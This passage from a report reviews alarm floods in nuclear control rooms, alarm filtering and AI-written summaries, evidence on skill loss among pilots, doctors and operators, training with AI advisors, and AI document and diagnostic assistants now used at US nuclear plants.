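Engineers usually set alarm limits one reading at a time, but the readings in a plant depend on each other. If a pump stops, the flow beyond it falls, a water level changes and a temperature may rise, and each can cross its own limit. *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants* (Song, Reinartz and colleagues, 2023) describes this spread of a fault as the hardest kind of alarm overload. All the alarms are correct, so adjusting the limits does not solve the problem.

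After a reactor trip, the plant is also no longer in the conditions for which engineers set many of the alarm limits. Low steam flow is a warning at full power but normal after a shutdown. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports in its 2003 study *Alarm Processing Methods* that a trip often produces hundreds of alarms in the first several minutes, and that operators typically have to ignore them at first.

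Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020), in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5*, counted alarms on a simulator of an American pressurised water reactor. The screen showed five alarms at full power and 105 after the researchers triggered a trip and a safety injection without any underlying fault. A planned shutdown from 8 per cent power, also without a fault, raised the count from 11 to 40.

Digital control rooms can make alarm floods worse because adding an alarm in software is easy. Langstrand and colleagues estimate that a trip might trigger 20 to 30 alarms spread over several panels in an older control room, and 150 to 200 on a single screen in an upgraded one.

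False alarms add to operators' workload. The NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) treats the alarm system and the operator as two detectors in series. An alarm limit close to the normal reading catches faults early, but ordinary fluctuations also cross it. Suppose a fault occurs once a year, and its alarm always detects it but also sounds falsely twice a month. Of the 25 alarms in a year, 24 are false, so an operator who doubts any given alarm will usually be right. Operators respond by demanding more evidence before they believe an alarm, so a more sensitive alarm can make the crew slower to act on a real fault.

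### Flood rates in guidance and in plants

Most industrial definitions of an alarm flood come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws on both and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The equipment maker ABB quotes two targets from EEMUA 191: less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA published the guide's fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

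Plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended peak of ten alarms in ten minutes with a figure of 350 for the power industry, which includes more than nuclear plants. Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering meeting reports that Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England, had 730 "alert" alarms and 5,970 "information" alarms a day in 1997. The alert alarms alone averaged about five every ten minutes, which is five times the steady target and close to the rate at which a flood is considered to end.

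Sizewell's rate was an average over ordinary days, and many of the alarms had little to do with faults. In March 1997, 70 of the plant's roughly 11,000 alarm points produced half the alert alarms. The number of alarms also varied with the time of day and the day of the week, which suggested that routine maintenance was a cause. In the simulator, the trip and safety injection added 100 alarms during a run of 10 to 15 minutes, about seven to ten times the flood threshold.

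The threshold is only a rough guide to what a crew can handle, because it counts every alarm equally. Thirty alarms that always come on together after a trip may take less thought than six that nobody has seen together before.

### Ways of thinning the alarms

A hypothetical example shows how the standard remedies work. Suppose a feedwater pump loses its lubricating oil and trips. The flow drops, the standby pump starts, and the water level in a steam generator dips. The crew gets six alarms: low oil pressure, pump trip, low flow, very low flow, standby pump running and low steam generator level.

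| Remedy | What the crew sees | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise | Pump trip and low steam generator level in red, the rest in yellow | The loss of oil that started everything |
| Mark the first alarm | Low oil pressure marked as first | The true order, if the time stamps are wrong |
| Suppress consequences | Low oil pressure and pump trip, without the flow alarms | A closed valve that keeps the flow low after the standby pump starts |
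| Keep only the most severe limit | Very low flow, without low flow | How quickly the flow fell |
| Change limits with plant mode | No low flow alarm once the reactor has tripped | A real loss of flow while decay heat still needs removing |
| Group related alarms | A single feedwater alarm | A second fault in the same group |

Fixed priorities often fail because an alarm's importance depends on what else is happening. Time stamps can also mislead, since Song and colleagues note that many alarms are stamped when the signal reaches the control room, not when the reading crosses the limit. Grouping alarms is safer if the shared alarm starts flashing again whenever another alarm in the group goes off. Sizewell already grouped some alarms in 1997, and its software lowered certain alerts to information alarms depending on the state of the plant.

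Designers can delete the alarms they take off the main display, keep them on a screen that operators open on request, or move them to a separate low-priority list. Deleting them is the riskiest choice because designers may not have foreseen every situation in which an alarm might matter.

The opposite remedy is to add alarms for things that should have happened but did not, such as control rods that fail to reach the bottom in time after a trip. This covers a gap that the other methods leave, but it adds more alarms. EPRI recommends a simpler compromise. It compared the alarm records of three trips at one site, listed the alarms that occurred in at least two of them, and proposed highlighting all other alarms without removing any. However, an alarm that is usual after a trip can still have an unusual cause, and this method would not highlight it.

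### Tests with operators

Cutting the number of alarms does not necessarily help the crew. In experiments at Halden in the 1980s, which the NRC reviewed, seven two-person crews worked through 12 scenarios with and without a filter that removed about half the alarms. Crews detected 81 per cent of events early in a scenario but only 51 per cent of late ones, and the filter made little difference. The researchers changed the display along with the filtering, so the results cannot separate the two effects.

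Two other studies in the review were more encouraging. In Japan, nine crews of three used a system that ranked alarms by colour according to what was happening in the plant. They identified the first fault no faster, but detected a second one sooner in three of four scenarios. In an EPRI test with 15 licensed operators, hiding the alarms that normally follow a trip halved the number of unusual alarms they missed. If these results hold more widely, the main benefit is that crews are better able to find a fault that occurs after they have settled on an explanation.

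The most careful experiment is the one that Brookhaven National Laboratory, the NRC and Halden published in 2000. Earlier studies had often compared whole alarm systems, so the researchers varied three features separately:

- They displayed about 1,400 alarms on tiles across eight screens, or only the important ones on tiles with a message list, or placed alarms within diagrams of the plant with a message list.
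- They removed no alarms, removed nuisance alarms (which halved the total), or also removed redundant ones (which left about a quarter).
- They put the removed alarms on a separate list or showed them only on request.

Six crews took part, each with one reactor operator and one turbine operator from the Loviisa plant in Finland. Every crew worked through 16 scenarios of 30 to 45 minutes, with one simpler and one more complex scenario for each of eight combinations of these features. The researchers measured the state of the plant, workload and situation awareness, and scored how many of the experts' expected actions each crew carried out.

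All the crews detected and handled the disturbances, and alarm design had no significant effect on the state of the plant. Crews scored 76 with the greatest reduction in alarms, about the same with no reduction, and 68 with the moderate reduction. If fewer alarms helped, the moderate condition should have fallen in between, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers ran many comparisons and used a looser significance threshold than usual (p < 0.1), and they warned that some effects would be spurious.

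When crews could see the removed alarms only on request, their situation awareness was better early in a scenario but worse late, though they performed no worse as a result. This pattern would be expected if the hidden alarms become more useful as an event develops.

The operators had much clearer preferences. All 12 ranked the unreduced alarms last, and ten ranked the greatest reduction first. Ten preferred to call up removed alarms on request instead of having a second list in view. But one said that preferring the greatest reduction assumed the logic was completely correct, and several worried that it might remove something important. These opinions show which designs operators are comfortable with, but they are poor evidence that a design helps crews intervene.

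The researchers thought the effects were small because all the alarm designs followed sound guidelines and the simulator also gave crews detailed plant displays. One operator stopped using the alarms after recognising the disturbance. Alarm design might therefore matter more in an older control room with fewer displays, which the researchers suggested testing. Six crews may also have been too few to reveal a moderate benefit or harm.

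Evidence from other tests is weaker. In another NRC study, researchers observed crews in full-scope training simulations after their plant adopted a new alarm system together with computerised procedures and graphic displays. Workload fell and crew members communicated differently, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the alarms. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant microworld*, university students did better with alarms that had three states instead of two, and trusted them more. The simulation was much simpler than a control room.

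### AI filters on simulated alarms

AI researchers were filtering alarms long before language models existed. *Practical alarm filtering* describes software written in LISP, a programming language popular in early AI research. Engineers first used the software in a pressurised water reactor, and it later cut alarm messages at a chemical plant by 90 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether operators did better with fewer messages.

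Newer filters learn from data which alarms to expect, so operators or trainers don't have to run each scenario and list the normal alarms by hand. Langstrand and colleagues trained a neural network on simulator runs to do this. The network takes about ten seconds of readings from 655 signals and predicts which of 751 alarms should be on. The software subtracts the prediction from each alarm's actual state, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. If an alarm is on and the network predicted 0.1, the difference of 0.9 is above the chosen threshold of 0.8, so the software marks the alarm as unexpected. If the network predicted 0.95, the software treats the alarm as normal.

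The researchers tested the filter with a slowly growing coolant leak that led to a trip and safety injection. It marked 36 of 105 alarms as unexpected, including seven of the first 50, and the researchers thought those seven pointed to the cause. In a planned shutdown, however, it wrongly marked six normal alarms as unexpected. When the researchers then simulated a burst steam pipe, it marked 46 more, because it was still comparing the plant with a normal shutdown. A filter of this kind removes few alarms once the plant's state is far from anything the filter was trained on. It also passed one of the new alarms as normal because the same alarm occurs in a normal shutdown. An error like this could hide a clue the crew needs, whereas extra alarms take up their time.

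Two former licensed operators from the plant on which the simulator is based reviewed the results on paper and were not convinced. One wrote that in the leak scenario the crew would already have tripped the reactor manually because of the falling pressuriser level and pressure, and would then be watching the plant more than the alarm screens. After the steam pipe burst, the screen still showed 89 alarms. The closing of the main steam valves was unexpected, but it was a consequence of the break and did not help to find the cause. The reviewer thought the filter might be more useful for faults that do not trip the reactor, or for a fault such as a relief valve opening by itself, where the crew could identify the valve to close from one alarm.

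Song and colleagues used a model of what each part of the plant is for instead of learning from past data. For each alarm, their software works backwards to possible causes and forwards to what each cause would produce, then ranks the causes by how well they explain all the alarms together. This reasoning can contradict itself. In their watermill example, the software predicts either a rise or a fall further on from the same low flow, depending on which path it follows, so they added rules for resolving such conflicts. The software found the true cause in every scenario they tried on a Halden simulator. An operator could follow its reasoning more easily than a neural network's, but they tested the algorithm without operators using it.

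### Summaries written by language models

A language model can go further than a filter and replace the alarm list with a few sentences. Cloud computing companies have a similar problem, because one failure can trigger alerts across many connected services. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that removes unneeded alerts, then retrieves system documents, explanations of the alert rules and records of past incidents for a language model. The model summarizes what failed, where, and what to do. The developers chose a general model over a slower one that reasons at length, because engineers need the summary quickly. A reactor crew would face the same trade-off between speed and care, but with more serious consequences.

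*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) suggests that language models might help reactor crews by adding to their own analysis of the alarms. Bye, who works at Halden, leaves open whether such a system would always have to be right and whether operators would trust it even when it was wrong. Developers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. An optional summary probably does not need to be that reliable if the plant's safety does not depend on it. It could still do harm, because a fluent summary that leaves out a second fault gives the crew no reason to look for one.

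### When the alarm system is wrong

Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed. Operators can reasonably be expected to notice false alarms, because they normally check an alarm against other instruments before acting on it. A missing alarm doesn't prompt such a check. The 2000 experiment shows that crews cope with a well-designed filter. It doesn't show whether they would notice if a filter removed something important, because the alarm logic it tested removed nothing that the operators later considered important.

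As a safeguard, one of the former operators who reviewed the neural network proposed sending plant data separately to the usual alarm display and to the AI, which would have its own screen, so that the crew could compare the two. This is better than letting the AI control the only display, but it works only if someone looks at the full alarm list during an upset. In the Halden experiment, operators were reluctant to scroll through alarm pages and often gave up when the workload was high. They would probably be no more willing to check a full list against a summary that already seemed to explain the event.

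Many operators also use alarms as a pattern. In the same experiment, they said they recognised tiles by position, often without reading them, and used the order of the alarms to work out how an event began. After a trip, they used the expected alarms to confirm that equipment had responded correctly. A filter that hides every normal alarm removes that confirmation, and a summary removes the layout as well. In the EPRI test, one operator objected to hiding the routine alarms because their timing helps a crew understand what is happening.

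Other studies in the NRC's review support this. Twenty-four chemical plant trainees did worse when alarms appeared as text one after another than when they appeared together in fixed places, and the gap widened as the number of alarms grew. A Japanese control room was designed to show alarms only on screens, but its designers added a conventional alarm system after operators had tried the design. In the Halden experiment, however, crews scored 88 with the full set of tiles and 75 with the mixed display in simpler scenarios, but 70 and 73 in complex ones. The pattern of tiles may become hard to read when a great many are lit.

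This suggests keeping a small set of important alarms in fixed places and putting any AI summary beside them. Experienced operators could then check the summary against a pattern they know, though operators who had worked only from summaries might never have learned it.

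## Studies of skill loss and retraining

Deskilling is the loss of manual or mental skill, in a person or a workforce, when a machine does the work. Reactor operators could lose their manual skill at the controls, their ability to diagnose faults or their memory of procedures, and these may fade at different rates. Forgetting procedures would matter least, because crews normally read them as they go. An AI advisor would take over fault diagnosis, the skill whose loss would matter most.

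### What a US licence requires

An operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep a licence active, according to the eCFR. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed operator before resuming. These rules keep operators used to the control room, but an operator can meet them in a quarter with no faults.

Operators practise handling faults during requalification, a training programme of up to two years that they repeat for as long as they hold a licence. They take a written examination and, every year, an operating test. The regulations list 27 manoeuvres and faults. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including start-ups, large power changes by hand, and losses of coolant, electricity and feedwater. The loss-of-coolant exercises cover coolant that has reached its boiling point, the condition the Three Mile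 Island crew failed to recognise.

The other 15 items on the list recur every two years. One is a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction, which is close to Bainbridge's problem of taking over from failed automation. The list does not include advisory software that stops working or gives wrong advice.

If the NRC approves, a plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job. Even under the list, some of the practice involves little hands-on work. Senior operators get credit for directing others, and a crew that rehearses an emergency at the real control panel may discuss its actions instead of carrying them out.

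The regulations set no minimum number of simulator hours. At Southern Nuclear, an American company, operators spend a week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work, according to its *National Safety Month* (2021). That is about eight weeks a year, allowing for holidays. If half of that time is in the simulator, each operator gets roughly 160 simulator hours a year. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors observe training or examinations at each site four times a year.

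Crews therefore train a great deal, but these figures do not show how much operators forget between sessions. A test at the end of a training week measures what operators can do just after a refresher. To measure forgetting, instructors would have to give crews an unannounced exercise at the start of the week and compare the results of crews that last practised the same fault at different times.

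Simulator databases could help measure skill loss in control room crews. The NRC's SACADA and South Korea's HuREX record how crews perform in simulator exercises, mainly so that analysts can estimate how often operators make particular errors. To detect forgetting, analysts would also need to know when a crew last practised each fault, because the crew may have recently practised a fault that is rare in the plant. The regulations do not require plants to measure forgetting and give no figure for it, so estimates of how fast licensed crews forget have to rely on studies of other work.

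### Forgetting how to start a plant

Of these studies, those with the task most similar to nuclear control room work used a simulated waste water plant. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up the plant, in three studies of 80 students each. The students trained for two hours, ending with four attempts from memory. A week later, three-quarters of them had a half-hour refresher. A week after that, all of them tried to start the plant again without help.

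In the first study, the start-up had 13 steps in a fixed order. In the second, the last steps depended on a temperature, and in the third, students had to run two sequences at once. The table gives the average output in litres for students who had no refresher and for those who practised the start-up as a refresher.

| Start-up task | No refresher: best training attempt | No refresher: first retest attempt | Practice: best training attempt | Practice: first retest attempt |
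|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Steps depend on a temperature | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

These numbers overstate the forgetting, because they compare each student's best attempt in training with the first attempt two weeks later. Comparing the groups at the retest avoids this problem. Students who had practised made 26 to 35 per cent of the possible mistakes, while those with no refresher made 53 to 67 per cent.

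Other students took a test in which they started the plant once, or did written exercises such as putting the steps in order. Students who practised made the fewest mistakes in all three studies, but they started the plant four times with the manual beside them, so they may have done better only because they had more attempts. On the task that depended on a temperature, students who had done the written exercises produced less than one litre on average. This is a reason to doubt that discussing emergency actions at a panel is as good as carrying them out.

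The students also had to check a tank level every 50 seconds. In the fixed-order study, those without a refresher made an average of 1.9 of the three checks in training but 0.3 at the retest. People struggling to remember one task may stop watching everything else, and in a control room they could miss a second fault.

The students had two hours of training and did not use the skill between sessions. Reactor operators train for about 18 months before they qualify, return to training every few weeks and have the procedure in front of them, so they should forget much less. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review of such research, reports that experienced and motivated people retain complex skills for longer and that even minor refreshers help. *What should I do now* reports that 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios after refresher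 training in virtual reality. All of this evidence concerns carrying out known actions, and none of the waste water students had to work out what was wrong with the plant.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested diagnosis as well as manual control. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering guidance display turned off.

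The pilots' hand-flying was nevertheless mostly intact. On arrival at the airport without these aids, they left the assigned course in one of 48 opportunities and missed an assigned speed in seven. They flew worst by hand when some of the automation was still on. After abandoning a landing, they made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with the steering display and automatic throttle on, but in only two of 32 when they controlled everything themselves.

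Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum height. The pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. This is close to Bainbridge's account of an operator who has no working picture of the plant.

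The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them.

| Fault | Pilots who noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or came near a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

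Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times before they resolved the problem. An operator might similarly feel uneasy about an AI advisor's diagnosis and still act on it.

The 2014 study by Casner and colleagues contradicts Bainbridge's claim about manual skill but supports her claim about knowledge. In an older experiment that they cite, pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember steps and recognise abnormal situations. The weakness of the 2014 study is that nobody had tested its pilots years earlier, and some may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults.

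Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This suggests that people who keep following what the automation does retain more skill, although the sample was small (16 pilots) and the correlation could also mean that weaker pilots are less attentive.

These pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, and on every flight they could have followed the navigation computer's work. Reactor crews get few chances on shift to follow the diagnosis of a serious fault, with or without software. They practice diagnosis in the simulator, so their skill depends more on training than the pilots' does.

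### Doctors who work with AI on some days

The pilots' automation followed fixed rules. The best-known evidence on AI that learns from data comes from colonoscopy. A doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021, turning it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

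The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The difference of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

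Something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could be responsible. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest, which would happen if those rates had been high by chance. With the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than their rate before it was introduced. Such software usually raises detection, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed.

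If the AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and were still examining patients without AI on many days. More plausibly, they searched less carefully because they had got used to help. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused when they have to decide without the AI.

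Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found such growths in more patients while using the AI, but their rate afterwards was not reliably different from their starting rate.

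This result does not rule out a loss like the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent. AI had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

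A control room whose AI advisor suddenly failed would be more like the Polish centres, because its operators would have been relying on the advisor until then and any bad habits would not have had time to wear off.

The evidence for deskilling by medical AI is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. The doctors' work also differs from a reactor operator's, because they search for growths many times a week and find one in about a quarter of their patients, whereas a reactor crew may go years without a serious fault. The colonoscopy studies are therefore more relevant to small, everyday checks, such as looking over trends for a slow drift, than to diagnosing a major accident.

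### Emergency skills that people seldom use

Emergency medicine is closer to reactor operation in how often people use the skill. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students practised reviving newborn babies on a simulator. In the groups retrained after two months, the average practical score fell from 16.3 at the first refresher to 14.8 at the start of the second. But the students began helping the baby to breathe sooner than they had at the start of the first refresher, and they knew more, so some parts of an emergency skill can evidently improve while others decline.

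*Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* reports that doctors who had learned emergency procedures for children performed less well six months after the course than just after it, regardless of experience, and that the benefit had gone after four years. The study recommends retraining every two years, which matches the longest interval in the US list for reactor operators, but the decline at six months suggests that people can lose considerable skill before then.

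These doctors were working by hand on a patient, without a procedure to read from or a crew to correct them. Research on experienced staff is also scarce. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that 30 of its 37 studies measured retention mainly to judge a teaching method, and few were designed to measure how skill declines.

### Whether simulators make up for lost practice

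Nuclear crews practise emergencies in simulators far more often than they meet them in the plant. Even in the least automated control rooms, ordinary shifts did not teach operators to handle a burst steam pipe. On this view, automating routine work removes little of the practice operators need for emergencies, and Bainbridge's argument applies mainly to industries that train less.

This reply is convincing for known emergencies and manual actions. Casner and colleagues found that even rarely practised manual skills held up well, and operators rehearse the main accidents every year or two. The reply is less convincing for diagnosis, which operators also practise on small problems during ordinary shifts, such as a drifting tank level or a pump that draws too much current. Diagnosing these problems probably exercises some of the same reasoning as diagnosing a serious fault, and an AI advisor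 would take them over first because they are common.

According to the foreword to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2009), plants now often run without interruption from one refuelling to the next, so operators have fewer chances to gain experience on the job and simulators have to supply more of it. This is close to Bainbridge's point that the most successful automation may need the most training.

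Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't provide practice with faults nobody has foreseen. The pilots' results are some evidence that this matters. Seven of the 16 said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, so pilots may learn to recognise those without learning how to approach an unfamiliar one.

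Instructors can partly prepare crews for unfamiliar events by combining known faults in new ways, so that no single procedure fits and the crew has to reason. Such an exercise might have prepared the Robinson crew better than the exercises it had. But a simulator reproduces only what its designers modeled, and a valve in Robinson's simulator behaved differently from the real one. The 2009 standard added a section on testing simulators after events at the plant, which helps later crews but gives no warning to the first crew that encounters a difference.

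### AI in training simulators

On 19 August 2026 GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear training simulators, and Nuclearn, which sells AI software to nuclear plants, announced that they would combine their products. Instructors could describe a scenario in ordinary language and have the software set it up. The software would also summarize trainees' performance, adapt quizzes to their results and explain the plant's physics during a session. Separately, Nuclearn plans to use simulator data to develop products that include decision support for operators.

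The companies call the collaboration an industry first and say it will improve training. These are sales claims, and the announcement includes no results from crews. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* repeated the plans in October without adding evidence.

Easier scenario writing could be the most valuable part. If an instructor can build an unusual combination of faults in minutes, crews may meet more situations they can't simply recognise. The quizzes are less promising for maintaining skill. Frank and Kluge report from their earlier work that people retain a procedure better when they are tested by carrying it out than when they are tested only on their knowledge of it. Automatic summaries could save instructors time, but an instructor who stops watching closely may not notice when a crew reached the right answer by luck.

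An advisor built on simulator data could reproduce an error like the one in Robinson's valve model, and a test on that simulator would not expose it. Crews trained on the same simulator would have learned the same error, so they would have no reason to question the advice. Checking the advisor against records from the real plant would catch some of these errors.

### Training with the advisor on, off or wrong

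Neither company describes exercises in which the operators' decision support is off or gives wrong advice. A plant that installs an AI advisor would need both kinds. Exercises with the advisor on teach crews to use it efficiently, but crews also need to practise diagnosing for themselves when it is off, and noticing its errors and deciding to overrule it when it is wrong.

Practising all three takes time. Suppose a crew now does 30 fault exercises a year, all without an advisor. If the plant divides those 30 equally, only ten will give full practice in unaided diagnosis, and the advisor will also be taking over some of the diagnosis on ordinary shifts. Keeping all 30 and adding ten of each new kind would bring the total to 50, or two-thirds more. A plant that bought the advisor partly to save effort might be reluctant to add 20 exercises a year.

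Wrong advice is also hard to rehearse realistically. If the advisor is wrong in a third of exercises but only once in several hundred uses in the plant, crews may learn to distrust it only in the simulator. Obvious errors would teach them little, so instructors would do better to use mistakes the advisor made in testing. They should also introduce these without notice, just as Casner's team disabled the pilots' warning system without telling them.

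Unless plants or regulators intervene, crews will probably come to train mostly with the advisor on, because a simulator has to resemble the control room closely and crews will want to practise the way they work. The US list of required exercises does not prevent this. Rules for some newer reactors let plants propose their own requalification examinations for NRC approval, according to the eCFR, so there too the plant or the regulator would have to ask for tests without the advisor. The most informative test would be an unannounced fault at the start of a training week with the advisor switched off. Plants would need to begin such tests before they install the advisor so that they have earlier results to compare with. The lack of such results also weakens the study of pilots.

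## AI advisors in plants and in prototypes

American plants still have time to run such tests, because most of them now use AI products that search documents rather than diagnose the running plant. Some advisors do read live instruments and propose a cause, but those that researchers have described in detail have run on simulators and test rigs.

### Earlier advisors

Control-room advisors are much older than language models. In the 1980s, developers built expert systems from rules, such as one that falling pressure together with water in the containment building suggests a coolant leak. Idaho National Laboratory's later computerised operator support system had the same general purpose.

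Few of these systems reached working control rooms, probably for several reasons. Someone had to write the rules for each plant and revise them after every modification, and the rules did not cover faults nobody had anticipated. Analogue control rooms also had no ready supply of data for software to read. Crews may also have had little reason to act on a diagnosis without an explanation. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, argue that operators need to know why and how something is wrong, not only that it is. They cite a 2017 paper on computerised operator support, which Vilim co-wrote, for the observation that operators naturally test whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms.

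### Document assistants in American plants

In November 2024 the start-up Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its software, Neutron Enterprise, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), called it the first generative AI on site at an American nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* describes it as a tool for searching documents. PG&E estimates that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, roughly the working time of seven or eight people. The first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. The software runs on eight graphics processors at the plant, without a cloud connection, so that internal documents stay there.

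A PG&E vice president described Neutron as a "copilot" but not a "decision-maker". A state-appointed safety committee, which first heard of the project from the news, sent a representative on two visits and had no safety concerns. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, considers document search low-risk because employees can go back to the old way of searching if it fails. That argument is stronger when the search finds no answer than when it gives a wrong one, because an employee has to open the original document to discover a mistake in a summary.

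In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to the whole US fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two parts. One answers questions in ordinary language, using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events at plants by meaning instead of keyword, and lets the user ask follow-up questions about them. The industry tried both for six months, and early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, three industry organisations helped develop and validate NIVA, which also draws on private records such as corrective procedures for equipment. Neutron remains the product for a single plant's own documents.

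Plants have taken up such products quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI in 2026 and that most did. Nuclearn, which also plans AI for training simulators, has more than 65 US partners. Atomic Canyon says the launch of NIVA brings AI into "everyday operational use". But the magazine stresses that neither company's language models are used anywhere near the operation of the plants. They help staff file paperwork with the regulator or find out how someone solved a problem before.

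### Where searching becomes advising

A document assistant has no instrument readings, so it cannot detect that a tank is running low, and it responds only when asked. The Robinson crew had a response sheet for the low tank alarm but did not open it, so a faster way to find the sheet would probably not have helped. At Browns Ferry, by contrast, a good document assistant might have found in seconds which of the working pumps could push water into the reactor.

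The distinction will be harder to draw if Atomic Canyon completes a third part of NIVA, an assistant for troubleshooting. World Nuclear News reports that the company was aiming to pilot it later in 2026. A tool that proposes causes for a fault is an AI advisor even if someone has to type in the symptoms. Its users may be engineers and maintenance staff who never touch the reactor controls, but a crew calls such people when it cannot explain a reading. If they come to rely on the tool for everyday faults, the crew's second opinion will be weaker, as it was in the pipeline accident near Marshall.

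It is less clear whether any commercial control room outside the United States uses an AI advisor. The Korean and Chinese prototypes described below ran on simulators, but a working plant in either country, or in France, could still have one.

### How a diagnosing advisor works

Dave and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory combined the laboratory's diagnostic software, PRO-AID, with OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 is now out of date, but the design is still a clear example of how an advisor can turn instrument readings into an explanation.

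1. Sensors supply temperatures, pressures and flows.
2. A physics model describes how the equipment behaves when nothing is wrong, using the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Engineers fit its constants to past data. Where the plant lacks a sensor, the software calculates the missing reading from other readings and treats the result as a "virtual sensor".
3. The software puts the readings into the model's equations and subtracts one side from the other. The difference, called a residual, should be zero apart from measurement noise. A statistical test decides whether it is too large to be noise.
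4. Each residual depends on particular sensors and components, so each fault produces its own pattern of residuals. The software looks for a fault whose pattern matches.
5. A symbolic layer, which is ordinary software and not a neural network, stores the connections between faults, residuals, components and sensors. It selects the facts that the language model receives. This version of GPT-4 could take in only about 12 pages of text at a time.
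6. The language model explains the diagnosis and answers the operator's questions.

A heat exchanger gives a simple example of a residual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hot and cold liquid sodium flow through one at the same rate. The hot side cools from 300°C to 200°C while the cold side warms from 150°C to 250°C. One side loses 100 degrees and the other gains 100, so the residual is zero. If the sensor at the hot outlet then starts to read 10 degrees too high, the hot side seems to lose only 90 degrees, and the residual is no longer zero. This residual alone cannot show whether a reading is wrong or something has happened to the equipment.

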